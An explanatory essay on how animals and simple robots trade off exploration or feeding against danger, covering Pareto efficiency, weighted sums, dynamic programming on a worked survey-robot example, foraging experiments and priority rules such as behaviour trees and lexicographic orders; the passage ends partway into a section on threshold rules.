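# How simple agents trade off conflicting goals: exploration, danger and the limits of priority rules

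## Several goals and one action at a time

Action selection is the problem of deciding what to do next when several goals call for different actions and only one action is possible at a time. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, illustrates it with a zebra on the African savannah. The zebra is short of food and water, so it has reason to graze and reason to head for the water hole. It can also see a predator nearby, so perhaps it should freeze and hope to go unnoticed. Each action is sensible on its own, but if the zebra freezes, it will still be hungry and thirsty.

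In *Modelling natural action selection*, Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007) describe this problem as common to animals and artificial agents, such as robots and computer programs. Ethologists (biologists who study behaviour), neuroscientists and robot builders have all worked on it.

### Agents, actions and arbitration

An *agent* is anything that senses its situation and repeatedly chooses one action from a set, such as a zebra or a program that moves a marker around a grid. The *actions* are mutually exclusive. Tyrrell defines them at the level where they compete for the same muscles, so sleeping, freezing and moving north each count as one action, while feeding is a family of actions (search, approach, eat). Tyrrell concedes that this is a simplification, because some animals can eat and walk at the same time. It does little harm, since "eat while walking" can be added as another action.

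A *goal* is a standard by which some actions are better than others, such as getting enough food or staying alive. The simulated animal in Tyrrell's thesis had 14 goals and 35 actions to choose from. *Arbitration* is the step that selects one action when an agent has several goals. Every agent with more than one goal needs it, because if each goal controlled the muscles separately, the agent would make a jumble of incompatible movements.

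Most agents make many choices, and what matters is their combined result. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) therefore compares whole *policies*. A policy determines which action the agent takes at each step. In the simplest case it is a table with one action for every situation. Because chance affects the results, the usual score for a policy is its *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A route that reveals 10 new map squares half the time and none the other half has an expected value of 5 squares. With a single goal, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value, but with several goals each policy has a separate expected value for each goal, and it is no longer obvious which policy is best.

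### Goals that call for actions and goals that rule them out

*Defining the Action Selection Problem* (Tyrrell, 1992) distinguishes *prescriptive* goals from *proscriptive* ones. Most goals are prescriptive, which means that they require the agent to do something. To satisfy hunger, for example, it must find food, approach it and eat it. Keeping away from a cliff is a proscriptive goal, because it rules out steps towards the cliff and leaves every other action open.

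One of Tyrrell's drawings shows an animal with a hazard to the north, good food to the west, and middling food and water together to the east. (It also shows a predator, which I leave aside here.) Tyrrell argues that the best move is east, where the animal gets some food and some water without approaching the hazard. But suppose the animal's brain first picks the most urgent goal, which here is avoiding the hazard, and then picks the action that serves that goal best. The animal then heads south, directly away from the hazard, and gets nothing to eat or drink. Tyrrell found this two-stage design in four well-known models of behaviour, including those of the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen.

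An agent that picks its goal first also cannot take *compromise actions*, which are not the best for any single goal but serve several well enough. Prescott and colleagues give the example of a predator that stalks two birds and heads for the space between them, in case one flies off.

Goals also differ in urgency. An animal will rarely die from delaying a meal unless it is already very hungry, but it may well die if it delays running from a predator. This difference is a large part of the appeal of putting safety first.

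Still, danger is seldom as clear-cut as a cliff. *Danger* here means the probability that an action destroys the agent or permanently disables it, and for many useful actions that probability is small but not zero. The rule "do not approach the cliff" is clear, but "do nothing that could kill you" would keep the zebra from ever walking to the water hole, so the agent needs a way to decide how much danger is too much.

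### Why exploration collides with danger

*Exploration* is acting to learn about or map what is not yet known. It is harder to reconcile with avoiding danger than goals such as eating are. A grazing animal can often find a safer meadow, but an exploring animal has to deal with unvisited places, whose danger it knows least about. Often it can learn how dangerous a place is only by going there.

Biologists call fear of the new neophobia and attraction to it neophilia. According to *Ravens (Corvus corax) use conspecifics and heterospecifics to navigate risky foraging scenarios*, neophobic animals encounter fewer dangers but spend less time finding and claiming new resources, while neophilic animals gather information but sometimes run into danger.

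Even a mouse's posture near an unfamiliar object can reflect a trade-off between learning and safety. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models the behaviour of 26 mice after an unfamiliar object appeared in an arena they already knew. The object was harmless, but the mice couldn't know that. At first they all approached cautiously, with the nose forward and the tail behind. Seventeen later switched to a more confident approach with the tail exposed, and nine never did. In the model, a cautious approach gives the mouse less information than a confident one but makes it easier to escape if a predator appears.

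The model could not fully separate two explanations for timidity. A timid mouse may expect more danger than a brave one, or it may expect the same danger and mind it more. The distinction matters to anyone who builds an agent, because expecting more danger is a belief, which experience can correct, while minding it more is a preference.

Simulated agents can be pushed to extremes that few animals would survive. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put learning programs into a grid world with lava, which is fatal, and ice, on which the agent slips at random. One program earned reward only for information gain, meaning steps expected to improve its predictions of what happens next. Over 10,000 steps it discovered more of the grid than any other program, but it died often because it kept returning to the ice, trying to predict its random slips, and slid into the lava.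 A second program earned reward only for "empowerment", a measure of how much control it had over where it would end up. It stayed where it started, so it never died but explored practically nothing.

When the researchers added the two rewards together, the program explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death. This result comes from only five runs per program, and the benefit was smaller in a more sophisticated program that had to learn its own representation of the grid from images. Empowerment is also only a proxy for safety, since it steers the agent off slippery ground even when there is no lava next to it. But the two programs that used only one reward each failed as expected, and neither explored well.

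### The survey robot

For example, a survey robot maps unknown terrain that its designers have divided into equal-sized cells. On each trip, it picks one of five routes.

| Route | New cells mapped | Danger per trip | Chance of surviving 20 such trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Detour | 4 | 0.001 | 98% |
| Scrub | 5 | 0.006 | 89% |
| Edge | 7 | 0.01 | 82% |
| Crossing | 10 | 0.05 | 36% |

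The last column is calculated from the one before it. A robot that always takes Crossing survives each trip with probability 0.95, so it survives 20 trips with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Repeating the trip 20 times therefore raises the risk of not surviving from 5% to about 64%.

If the robot is destroyed, the mission ends and no more mapping is done, but the data it has already sent is not lost because it transmits as it goes.

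Simon, Richley and colleagues (2024) study a problem like the survey robot's in *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment*. A team of robots collects rewards, such as images, at the points of a network. Each link in the network has a known probability of destroying a robot that travels along it, so a robot's chance of reaching a given point is the product of its chances of surviving each link on the way. As with the survey robot, the team keeps the reward from a point even if the robot is later destroyed. In a related problem that they mention, the robot must instead carry its goods home, and it earns nothing if it is lost on the way back.

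The survey robot has exact information about the danger of every route, which real explorers seldom have. Its two goals still conflict, because Crossing is better for mapping and Stay is better for safety.

### What efficiency settles

Some choices need no trade-off. Suppose the robot had a sixth route, Gully, with 4 new cells and a danger of 0.006. Detour maps as many cells with less danger, so there is no reason to take Gully, however much or little one cares about losing the robot. Detour *Pareto-dominates* Gully, which means it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. An option that no other option dominates is *Pareto-efficient*, and the set of all such options is the *Pareto front*.

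All five original routes are Pareto-efficient. The table lists them in order of new cells, from 0 to 10, and the danger also rises at every step, from 0 to 0.05. In any pair, the route that maps more new cells is also more dangerous, so neither dominates the other.

Scrub stays on the list because no single route beats it on both counts. Detour maps fewer cells, and Edge is more dangerous. It stays even though going from Detour to Scrub adds 0.005 to the danger for one extra cell, while going on from Scrub to Edge adds only 0.004 for two more.

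Efficiency, then, rules out Gully but can't choose among the remaining options. Roijers and colleagues make the general point that, with several objectives, we can't tell which policy is optimal without information about how to prioritise them. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. Their algorithm searches for the efficient plans, and a human picks one according to how much the robots are worth to them. Current work on learning agents often takes a similar approach. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims at a whole range of efficient policies because the preferred trade-off is hard to predict and can change over time. For example, a walking robot may do best to move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when it has little left.

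Neither a zebra nor a robot out of radio contact can have someone else choose among its goals, so something in the agent itself has to choose.

### Ranking goals or pricing them

One way to handle conflicting goals is to rank them. A *priority rule* serves the higher-ranked goal first, however badly the lower-ranked ones do as a result. The strictest version is the *lexicographic order*, in which a lower goal counts only when all higher ones are tied. A *threshold rule* is less strict and treats the higher goal as satisfied once it reaches a set level. With a limit of 0.01 on the danger of a trip, the survey robot would rule out Crossing and take Edge, the remaining route that maps the most. Engineers often write such limits as constraints. Roijers and colleagues are explicit that a constraint is a priority, because any policy that meets it ranks above any policy that fails it, however well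 the failing policy does on everything else. An earlier version of the robot-team problem maximized reward subject to a minimum probability of survival for each robot. Priority rules are attractive because nobody has to say how many map cells a robot is worth.

The other family uses a *utility function*, which gives each outcome one number so that all goals can be compared on one scale. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The simplest kind is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies the score on each goal by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights set an *exchange rate*, the amount of one goal that the agent gives up for one unit of another. If the designers count losing the robot as equal to losing 200 cells, the danger of Crossing subtracts 0.05 × 200 = 10 cells, which cancels everything the route gains. Edge loses 2 cells for danger and scores 5, the best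 of the five. If the robot is worth only 50 cells, Crossing scores 7.5 against 6.5 for Edge, and the robot should take Crossing.

So the answer can depend on a number that somebody has to choose, and people are not good at choosing it. Roijers and colleagues note that setting weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They also cite an opposing view, computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that maximising the expected total of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. If Sutton is right, a suitable number always exists, but the designer still has to find it.

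## What the best trade-off would be when both goals serve one end

If the survey robot exists only to make maps, its designers can calculate the weight on danger instead of guessing it. Losing the robot then matters only because it won't map anything afterwards, so the loss is the number of cells it would otherwise have gone on to map.

### The price of danger

V(k) is the expected number of new cells the robot will map if it still works, has k trips left and always takes the best route. With no trips left, it can map nothing more, so V(0) = 0.

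Now give the robot one more trip. It takes a route and sends back the cells. With probability (1 − danger) it survives, and it then has k trips left, which are worth V(k) cells. (To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that any accident happens at the end of a trip, after the robot has sent everything.) The best route is the one with the highest total:

V(k+1) = max over routes of [cells + (1 − danger) × V(k)]

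Multiplying out the bracket gives cells − danger × V(k) + V(k). The final V(k) is the same for every route, so it can't affect the choice. This leaves an ordinary weighted sum, cells − danger × V(k). The weight on danger, which sets how much mapping the robot should trade for safety, is the value of the future it would lose.

We can find the values by working backwards from the last trip, a method called dynamic programming. On the last trip there are no later trips to lose, so Crossing is best with 10 cells and V(1) = 10. One trip earlier, Crossing is worth 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5 cells and Edge is worth 7 + 0.99 × 10 = 16.9, so Crossing is best again and V(2) = 19.5. Here are the scores, cells − danger × V(k), for some larger values of k, with the highest in bold. Stay always scores 0.

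| Trips that follow this one | Cells at stake, V(k) | Crossing | Edge | Scrub | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **10.00** | 7.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 74 | **6.30** | 6.26 | 4.56 | 3.93 |
| 10 | 80 | 5.99 | **6.20** | 4.52 | 3.92 |
| 63 | 336 | −6.81 | 3.64 | 2.98 | **3.66** |
| 999 | 2,564 | −118.19 | −18.64 | −10.38 | **1.44** |

Crossing maps 3 more cells than Edge but carries 0.04 more danger, so the two are equally good when 75 cells are at stake (0.04 × V(k) = 3). Edge maps 3 more cells than Detour but carries 0.009 more danger, so those two are equally good at about 333 cells. Crossing is therefore best when 9 or fewer trips follow, Edge when 10 to 62 follow, and Detour when 63 or more do.

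Scrub is never best, although no single route dominates it. It beats Detour only when fewer than 200 cells are at stake and beats Edge only when more than 500 are. Stay is never best in a finite mission either, because it would need more than 4,000 cells at stake. A robot that took Detour forever would map 4,000 cells on average before an accident ended its work, and no finite mission is worth quite that much. (An endless mission has an odd feature. V is then exactly 4,000, Stay and Detour tie, and a robot that always broke the tie in favour of Stay would put off its work forever.)

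Over 1,000 trips, then, the robot should take Detour 937 times, Edge 53 times and Crossing for the last 10, if it lasts that long. It has about a 39% chance of surviving all the Detour trips. This is how the policy compares with taking the same route every time:

| Policy | Expected cells, 20 trips | Expected cells, 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Always Crossing | 128 | 200 |
| Always Edge | 127 | 700 |
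| Always Detour | 79 | 2,529 |
| Best route each time | 140 | 2,565 |

In the short mission, always taking Crossing does slightly better than always taking Edge, even though the robot is still working at the end only 36% of the time with Crossing, against 82% with Edge. A high chance of survival adds little when the robot has little left to gain by surviving.

The table also shows how much harm a badly chosen weight can do. A weight of 200 cells is about right when 31 trips follow. If the designers fixed it at 200 for the whole 1,000-trip mission, the robot would take Edge every time and map 700 cells, barely a quarter of what it could have mapped. With a fixed weight of 2,500, it would take Detour every time and map only 36 fewer cells than under the best policy. So a constant weight can be good enough if it is roughly right for most of the mission.

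### Deaths per unit of food

When a mission has no set end, the best policy is to pick the route with the least danger per cell. A robot that always takes the same route makes, on average, 1/danger trips before an accident and so maps cells/danger in total: 4,000 for Detour, 833 for Scrub, 700 for Edge and 200 for Crossing.

Biologists have a version of this rule for feeding animals. Gilliam and Fraser proposed in 1987 that an animal should "minimize μ/f", where μ is its death rate while feeding and f is the rate at which it gets food. The reasoning takes only a few steps. It starts from a formula in Lima and Dill (1990), in *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation*, a review of how animals respond to predators. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, write it as:

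P(killed) = 1 − exp(−αdT)

Here α is how often the animal encounters predators, d is its chance of dying in an encounter, and T is the time it spends exposed. The death rate μ is αd. Suppose the animal needs a fixed amount of food, F, before it can breed. At feeding rate f, collecting it takes F/f units of time, so the chance of surviving long enough is exp(−μF/f). This chance is highest where μ/f is lowest. Moving to a place with twice the danger therefore improves the animal's chance only if it can feed more than twice as fast there.

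The derivation assumes that the amount of food needed is fixed, both rates stay constant, the animal won't starve in the meantime, and it gains nothing by finishing early. A deadline breaks the last assumption. An animal that must reach a certain size before winter may have to feed somewhere with a worse ratio because feeding in the better place is too slow. The robot does much the same when it turns to Edge and Crossing near the end of its mission.

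Older models of feeding assumed that animals maximise energy per unit of time. The μ/f rule gives the same result when every place is equally dangerous. Gotceitas writes in *Foraging and predator avoidance* that energy-maximising models commonly fail to predict where animals feed when places differ in danger.

Gilliam and Fraser tested their rule on creek chub, a small freshwater fish. They calculated in advance how much food the more dangerous of two feeding sites would need before the fish should leave the safer one for it. The fish's choices in the experiments agreed well with the predictions. This is better evidence than most in the field, because the rule could have been wrong by a measurable amount. Even so, Gilliam and Fraser recommended it only "perhaps in modified form".

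In a larger experiment, reported in *An Experimental Test of the Effects of Predation Risk on Habitat Use*, Werner, Gilliam and colleagues (1983) divided a pond 29 metres across and stocked both halves with identical populations of bluegill sunfish in three sizes. They then put eight largemouth bass into one half. The smallest bluegills were easy prey for the bass, and the largest were too big to eat. The small fish moved to feed in less profitable habitats when bass were present, according to the interview site Reflections on Papers Past. The other half of the pond served as a control, showing where small bluegills feed when there are no bass to avoid.

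### What an animal has to lose

The μ/f rule leaves out the animal's own condition. The robot's calculation includes it, since the weight it gives to danger depends on how much future is at stake. In biology, the same idea is called the *asset-protection principle*, and it comes from the mathematician Colin Clark. Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, states it as two predictions. An animal should take fewer risks with predators as it builds up assets, which are anything that will contribute to its later reproduction, such as body size. But it should generally accept more risk later in the feeding season.

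The robot shows both effects. It already takes more risks as its mission runs out. To see the effect of assets, suppose the robot has one trip left and can no longer transmit. It has to carry its data home, so an accident would destroy everything it has stored. The more it has stored, the more it has to lose, and the safer its best route becomes. With nothing stored, Crossing is best, at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 cells. With 100 cells stored, Edge is better, because 0.99 × 107 is 105.9 while 0.95 × 110 is 104.5. With 400 stored, Detour is best, at 403.6 to Edge's 402.9.

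Over a growing season, a young fish gets bigger, which is a reason for caution, but it also has less time left to grow, which is a reason for boldness. Whether it should become more cautious or bolder depends on which effect is stronger.

A hungry animal has a further reason to take risks, because it can starve if it avoids food. *Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) models an animal whose only aim is to stay alive. At each step it either rests in a refuge, where it is safe but finds no food, or forages, with a 40% chance of finding food and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked. It burns energy all the time and starves if its fat reserves reach zero. But an animal with full reserves is three times as likely to be killed by a predator as one with empty reserves.

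The best policy was a single threshold. With these numbers, the animal should forage when it has 19 units of energy or fewer and otherwise rest. Below the threshold, a little more fat prevents more deaths from starvation than it causes from predation, and above it the reverse is true. When Higginson and colleagues made foraging more dangerous, the threshold fell, so the animal should then keep smaller reserves and accept a higher risk of starving.

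The threshold comes from comparing two ways of dying, so it moves when either becomes more likely. An observer who watched one animal in one habitat could easily mistake the resulting behavior for a fixed ranking ("eat first when hungry, hide first when not"). A designer who copied the threshold of 19 into an agent for a more dangerous habitat would make it forage too much.

Setting the threshold too low did much more harm than setting it too high, because starvation rises very steeply as reserves shrink, while predation rises slowly as they grow. At the best threshold, predators caused most deaths. Starvation was rare because the animal kept reserves, so its rarity doesn't mean that the animal worried too much about food. The robot has no such general asymmetry, because too little caution ruins a mission of 1,000 trips while too much ruins one of 20.

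The best policy can also look like dithering. *Leaving safety to visit a feeding site* (Rands, 2017) used dynamic programming to find the best policy for an animal whose refuge is some distance from its food. In every policy, the animal heads for the food when its reserves are very low and for home when they are high. But in about 70% of the 50,000 sets of conditions tested, an animal with reserves in between should sometimes wait in the open, partway to the food. Waiting there is a compromise action that shortens the next journey and still leaves a fairly short dash home if a predator appears. It was mostly worthwhile where predators were rare.

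### Experiments on food and predators

Much evidence shows that hunger changes how much danger animals accept. Three-spined sticklebacks, small fish that hunt water fleas, eat fastest in the densest part of a swarm. But the many moving targets there are confusing and probably make it harder for the fish to notice an attacker. In *Influence of a predator on the optimal foraging behaviour of sticklebacks*, Milinski and Heller (1978) showed sticklebacks a model of a predatory bird. The fish then attacked thinner parts of the swarm, as a mathematical model of the trade-off had predicted. Lima and Dill report that, in the same line of work, hungry fish attacked the dense part and partly fed fish attacked the thinner parts.

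Other species show similar effects:

- In *The influence of hunger, shoal size and predator presence on foraging*, bluntnose minnows went without food for 5, 24 or 72 hours. The hungrier they were, the sooner they began to feed, while the presence of a predator delayed them.
- Great tits must lower their heads to break up food, so they stop now and then to look around. Lima and Dill describe an experiment in which food-deprived tits looked around less, and handled each item faster, than birds that had eaten more.
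- Juncos, which are small American songbirds, began feeding in the dim and dangerous light of early morning only if they could feed near cover or if their energy reserves were dangerously low.

These results fit the theory but are only a weak test of it, because a crude rule such as "hide unless hungry" would also make hungry animals bolder. To tell a trade-off from a ranking, experimenters have to vary the amount of food or the danger that comes with it, and see whether the animal's choice changes at a sensible point.

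Grey squirrels come closer to such a test. They sometimes carry food to the trees before eating it, and Lima and Dill report that they do so more often when the item is large and the trees are near. Both tendencies follow from the time spent in the open. A large item takes long to eat, so eating it under cover avoids a lot of exposure, and the trip adds less exposure when the trees are close. Squirrels also pass up small items that would give them more energy per second of handling for larger ones they can take to cover. They do this less when the trees are far away.

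Ants provide an even better test. Lima and Dill describe an experiment in which Nonacs and Dill gave laboratory colonies two sugar solutions, one 2 to 16 times as strong as the other. Without a predator, the ants fed mainly from the richer solution. When the researchers put a larger, predatory ant species there, the response depended on the difference in strength. If the difference was fairly small, the ants switched to the weaker, safer solution and worked faster, which kept the colony's intake roughly constant. If the safe solution was too weak for that, they fed from the rich one even though some were killed.

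The experiment rules out a strict ranking in either direction. A colony that always put safety first would have stayed with the safe solution however weak it was, and a colony that always put food first would never have left the rich solution. The experiment doesn't rule out a threshold rule such as "feed safely as long as the colony gets its usual intake", which would produce much the same pattern. A worker ant is also an unusual decision-maker because it doesn't normally breed, so when it dies the colony loses a worker but no future offspring.

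Abrahams and Dill measured the trade-off between food and danger more directly in 1989, with guppies. They offered groups of fish two feeders, one with a predator nearby, and used the way the fish divided between them to estimate how much extra food would offset the danger. An experimenter can check the estimate by adding that much food at the dangerous feeder and seeing whether the fish treat the two feeders alike. Lima and Dill list the guppies among many freshwater animals that trade food against the risk of predators. The estimate applies to particular fish with a particular predator, and the theory gives no reason to expect the same amount for a hungrier group.

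### When danger is the same everywhere

The best response to danger for an agent that explores depends on whether the danger is local or general. The agent can avoid a single dangerous place by going elsewhere. When every place is equally dangerous, the best place under the μ/f rule is the one with the most food, so the agent's choice of place may not change, although the value of moving around does.

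Eccard and Liesenjohann (2008), in *Foraging Decisions in Risk-Uniform Landscapes*, start from a standard rule that an animal should leave a patch of food when the food it still gets per minute no longer makes up for the energy it burns, the danger it faces and the value of whatever else it could be doing. The alternatives usually include finding new food, looking for mates and defending territory. If all of these are dangerous too, they are worth less, so the animal should stay longer in its current patch.

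They tested this on 12 male bank voles in an indoor arena with 25 trays of millet mixed into sand. The trays were either covered by a metal lattice or left in the open. Ground-dwelling rodents avoid open ground because of birds of prey. The voles foraged for about 11 minutes in both conditions. In the open, they spent half of that time at 24% of the trays, compared with 40% under cover, and took 0.51 grams of food instead of 0.72. They kept foraging in nearly empty trays while others were untouched.

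*So many choices, so little time* (Mendes Ferreira, Dammhahn and Eccard, 2023) shows the loss of exploration more clearly. In the study, 19 bank voles spent 24 hours at a time in similar arenas. They travelled about 745 metres on average in the dark and under a net, but only 280 in the light and without cover, where they saw far less of the arena's food. The study changed light and cover together, so it can't show which mattered more.

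### Where animals depart from the best trade-off

The voles gained nothing from their caution, because no hawk could get into either arena. They'd also had several days beforehand to get used to the place. Their caution still seems reasonable, because voles can't see the actual probability of an attack. They seem to follow a rule that makes sense in the wild, where open ground is a good sign of danger.

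The same kind of error harms other animals more. *The Many Faces of Fear* (Preisser and Bolnick, 2008) describes an experiment in which researchers glued spiders' mouthparts shut and released them among grasshoppers. The spiders couldn't kill anything, but the grasshoppers moved from nutritious grasses to poorer plants to avoid them, and more of them starved. Preisser and Bolnick point out that risking starvation can be the right choice if it lowers the chance of capture by more than it raises the chance of starving. That may have been the case with normal spiders, but avoiding these ones made the grasshoppers no safer.

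Some animals don't appear to assess danger at all. Many nocturnal species feed less under a bright moon, when predators can see them. Lima and Dill mention a fruit bat that does so even when heavy cloud hides the moon, which suggests it follows the lunar cycle instead of the light. Attention is another limit. Young Atlantic salmon that had seen a model trout for 30 seconds fed differently for up to two hours and more often snapped at things they couldn't eat. The researchers attributed this mainly to the difficulty of watching for a predator and judging food at the same time.

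And sometimes the behaviour may benefit another creature. Sticklebacks with parasites react much less to predators than healthy ones do. They may be hungrier because the parasite uses up their energy, in which case the theory explains their behaviour well. But the parasite may also be manipulating them for its own benefit. Lima and Dill leave both explanations open.

This last example shows a weakness in the whole approach. To prove that an animal is too bold or too timid, a researcher needs to know the actual danger, the value of the food and the animal's prospects, and almost nobody knows all three. When the behaviour doesn't fit the prediction, the researcher can usually adjust one of them until it does. I would most trust results like those with the chub, where Gilliam and Fraser predicted a number in advance.

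### When the goals serve no single end

Everything so far depends on Milinski and Heller's explicit assumption that natural selection should lead each animal to maximise its *inclusive fitness*, roughly its own reproduction plus its effect on that of its relatives. Gains and losses can then be measured on the same scale. Nonacs and Blumstein (2010) treat defence the same way. Growing spines, fleeing and feeding in poor but safe places all use energy that the animal could have put into offspring.

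An artificial agent's goals need not have such a common currency. On the survey robot's last trip, V(0) is zero, so danger does not count against a route, and if there were a route with 11 cells and certain destruction, the robot should take it. Most owners would object because they would want the robot back for reasons unrelated to this map, perhaps to use it elsewhere or put it in a museum.

The calculation can account for that if somebody decides what the surviving robot is worth. If it is worth 300 cells, for example, V(0) is 300 instead of zero, and on the last trip Edge scores 4 while Crossing scores −5. If it is worth more than 4,000 cells, the robot should never leave its base. The loss calculated from future mapping is therefore a minimum, and the owners have to add whatever else they would lose.

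In a 1,000-trip mission, the owners' disagreement about that addition matters surprisingly little. For any value from zero to just under 4,000 cells, Detour remains the best route for the first 937 trips, because the mapping still to come justifies being careful but not staying at home. The owners could wait to settle their disagreement until 63 trips were left.

A goal that is separate from mapping is harder to fit in. If hikers use the path along Edge and the robot might injure one, working backwards from the last trip can't determine how many cells an injury should count for, because an injury doesn't reduce the number of cells mapped.

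## Rule-based arbitration: rankings, thresholds and limits

The survey robot's owners may never agree on how many map cells a hiker's injury is worth, but they can easily agree that the robot should take Detour when hikers are on the path along Edge. A rule like this resolves a conflict between goals without anyone having to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Designers write such rules as ordered lists of conditions and actions, strict rankings of outcomes, rankings with thresholds, or limits on the total danger of a mission. Any of these might be called "safety first", but they make the robot behave very differently.

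### Ordered lists of conditions and actions

An ordered list consists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The agent reads its sensors, goes down the list and takes the first action whose condition holds. Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* describes robot controllers built this way. One uses three rules to drive a robot to a chosen spot. If the robot is at the spot, it does nothing; if it is facing the spot, it moves forward; otherwise, it rotates. The robot checks the conditions continuously, so if something knocks it off course, it starts rotating again.

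The survey robot could use this list on its 1,000-trip mission:

1. If hikers are on the path along Edge, take Detour.
2. If 9 or fewer trips follow this one, take Crossing.
3. If 62 or fewer trips follow, take Edge.
4. Otherwise, take Detour.

Rules 2 to 4 are the policy that dynamic programming found to be best. Following it takes at most two comparisons, although finding it required a calculation over every trip. A list of rules can therefore encode an excellent trade-off, as long as someone has worked it out in advance for the right mission.

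Rules don't have to be listed in order of their goals' importance. Rule 1 is at the top because the hikers matter most, but in that position it also sends the robot along Detour on its last ten trips, when Crossing would have kept it well away from them. Moving rule 1 below rule 2 protects the hikers just as well and maps more cells. Nilsson's lists aren't sorted by importance either. The programmer puts the finished state at the top and works backwards, so that each action normally brings about a condition higher up.

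The best-known robot design of this family is Rodney Brooks's *subsumption architecture*. In Brooks (1986), *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, several layers of control run at the same time. The lowest layer moves the robot away from whatever approaches and halts it before a collision. The next makes the robot wander, with a new heading about every ten seconds. The third picks a distant place that looks reachable and steers the robot toward it. A higher layer can take over from a lower one by replacing some of its internal signals.

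With only the lowest layer running, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until something moved towards it. Two people could herd it through doors, but it did not roam on its own until Brooks added the wandering layer.

Although exploration therefore sits above avoidance in this design, the robot still avoids obstacles because the higher layers use the lower ones instead of switching them off. The wandering layer treats each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, adds these forces to the intended heading, and steers in the resulting direction. The robot curves around obstacles as it explores, and the lowest layer still halts it if something is directly ahead. Brooks reports that the robot hit nothing in several hours of running, although the people around it took care to move slowly.

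*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes a simpler form of the architecture that is a true priority list. Each controller signals whether its task applies, and the highest-ranked controller whose task applies controls the motors. In the book's example, "stop if overheated" outranks "recharge if needed", which outranks everything else. *A Behavior-based Approach for Multi-agent Q-learning for Autonomous Exploration* (Ray, Majumder and Mukhopadhyay, 2011) ranks four tasks for an exploring robot: hunger (keeping itself powered), avoiding obstacles, seeking the goal and following a line. Hunger comes first because a robot without power can't do anything else. Despite this ranking, the robot sometimes compromises between tasks. For example, if the goal and an obstacle are both straight ahead, it moves forward and to one side.

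Game programmers developed a tidier version, the *behaviour tree*. Its branches end in conditions and actions, each of which returns success, failure or (for an action) still running. A "fallback" node tries its branches from left to right and stops at the first that doesn't fail, so it works as a priority list. A "sequence" node uses the same order but stops at the first branch that doesn't succeed. The program reruns the tree many times a second, so a higher-ranked branch can interrupt a lower one.

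Colledanchise and Ögren build a tree for Pac-Man, a game character that eats pills in a maze while ghosts chase it. The first branch of the fallback is a sequence that checks whether a ghost is close and, if so, moves Pac-Man as far from all the ghosts as possible. If no ghost is close, the sequence fails at its first step and Pac-Man follows the second branch, which is to eat pills. Some pills temporarily make the ghosts edible, so in the next version the programmer adds a branch for chasing them, without having to restructure the rest of the tree.

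### A strict ranking of outcomes

Unlike a rule list, the lexicographic order requires a measure of how good each outcome is. It takes each action's score on every goal, together with a ranking of the goals, and returns the best action. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* defines the order for lists of scores a and b. List b is better than a if b has the higher score on the highest-ranked goal where they differ. Dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter that differs.

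For the survey robot, "least danger first, then most cells" always selects Stay. Stay is the only route with no danger, so nothing ties with it and the robot never compares the numbers of cells. "Most cells first" always selects Crossing because no other route matches its number of cells, and Crossing has a 99% chance of losing the robot over 100 trips. Exact ties are rare when the first goal is a measured quantity, so the second goal rarely affects the choice.

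For these five routes, a utility function can produce the same order as "least danger first" by using a weighted sum with a weight of more than 4,000 cells on danger. If a route with 4 cells and a danger of 0.0001 is added, the weight has to exceed 40,000 to keep Stay on top. Each new route with a smaller danger can require a larger weight, and no single weight is large enough for all possible routes.

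More complicated functions fail too. *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* (Debreu, 1954) shows that if the goals can vary continuously, no function that gives each outcome one real number can reproduce the lexicographic order. The usual proof starts by assuming that such a function exists. At each level of danger between 0 and 1, a route that maps 2 cells is better than a route that maps 1, so its number is higher, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Every such gap contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers). Gaps for different levels of danger can't overlap, because both routes at the lower level beat both routes at the higher one, so each level has a fraction of its own. But there are more levels of danger between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

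The lexicographic order is not *continuous*. A preference is continuous if, whenever one option is strictly better than another, small enough changes to either option leave the first one better. Suppose a series of routes each map 10 cells, with dangers of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on. "Least danger first" ranks Stay above every one of them, but it ranks the route they approach, which maps 10 cells with no danger, above Stay.

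An agent can violate continuity and still be consistent. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives, from a set of axioms, an agent that ranks gambles by comparing lists of expected utilities instead of single numbers. Rizza discusses utility functions whose values are not real numbers and need not obey the *Archimedean property*, the rule that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number. A strict ranking violates this rule because no number of map cells is worth as much as even the smallest reduction in danger.

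Debreu's result is a problem for Sutton's reward hypothesis because it describes a clear preference that no single number can represent. I think the problem is small, because few people hold such a preference. Someone who ranks safety strictly first has to give up a complete map to lower the danger from 0.0010000 to 0.0009999. Most people who ask for safety first mean that the robot should be safe *enough*.

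### Thresholds

A threshold rule also needs a set level for each higher-ranked goal. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) introduced such rules to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its example is a hungry donkey halfway between two plates of food. While the donkey eats from one plate, somebody may steal the other. If it puts preventing theft first, it stands guard in the middle until it starves.

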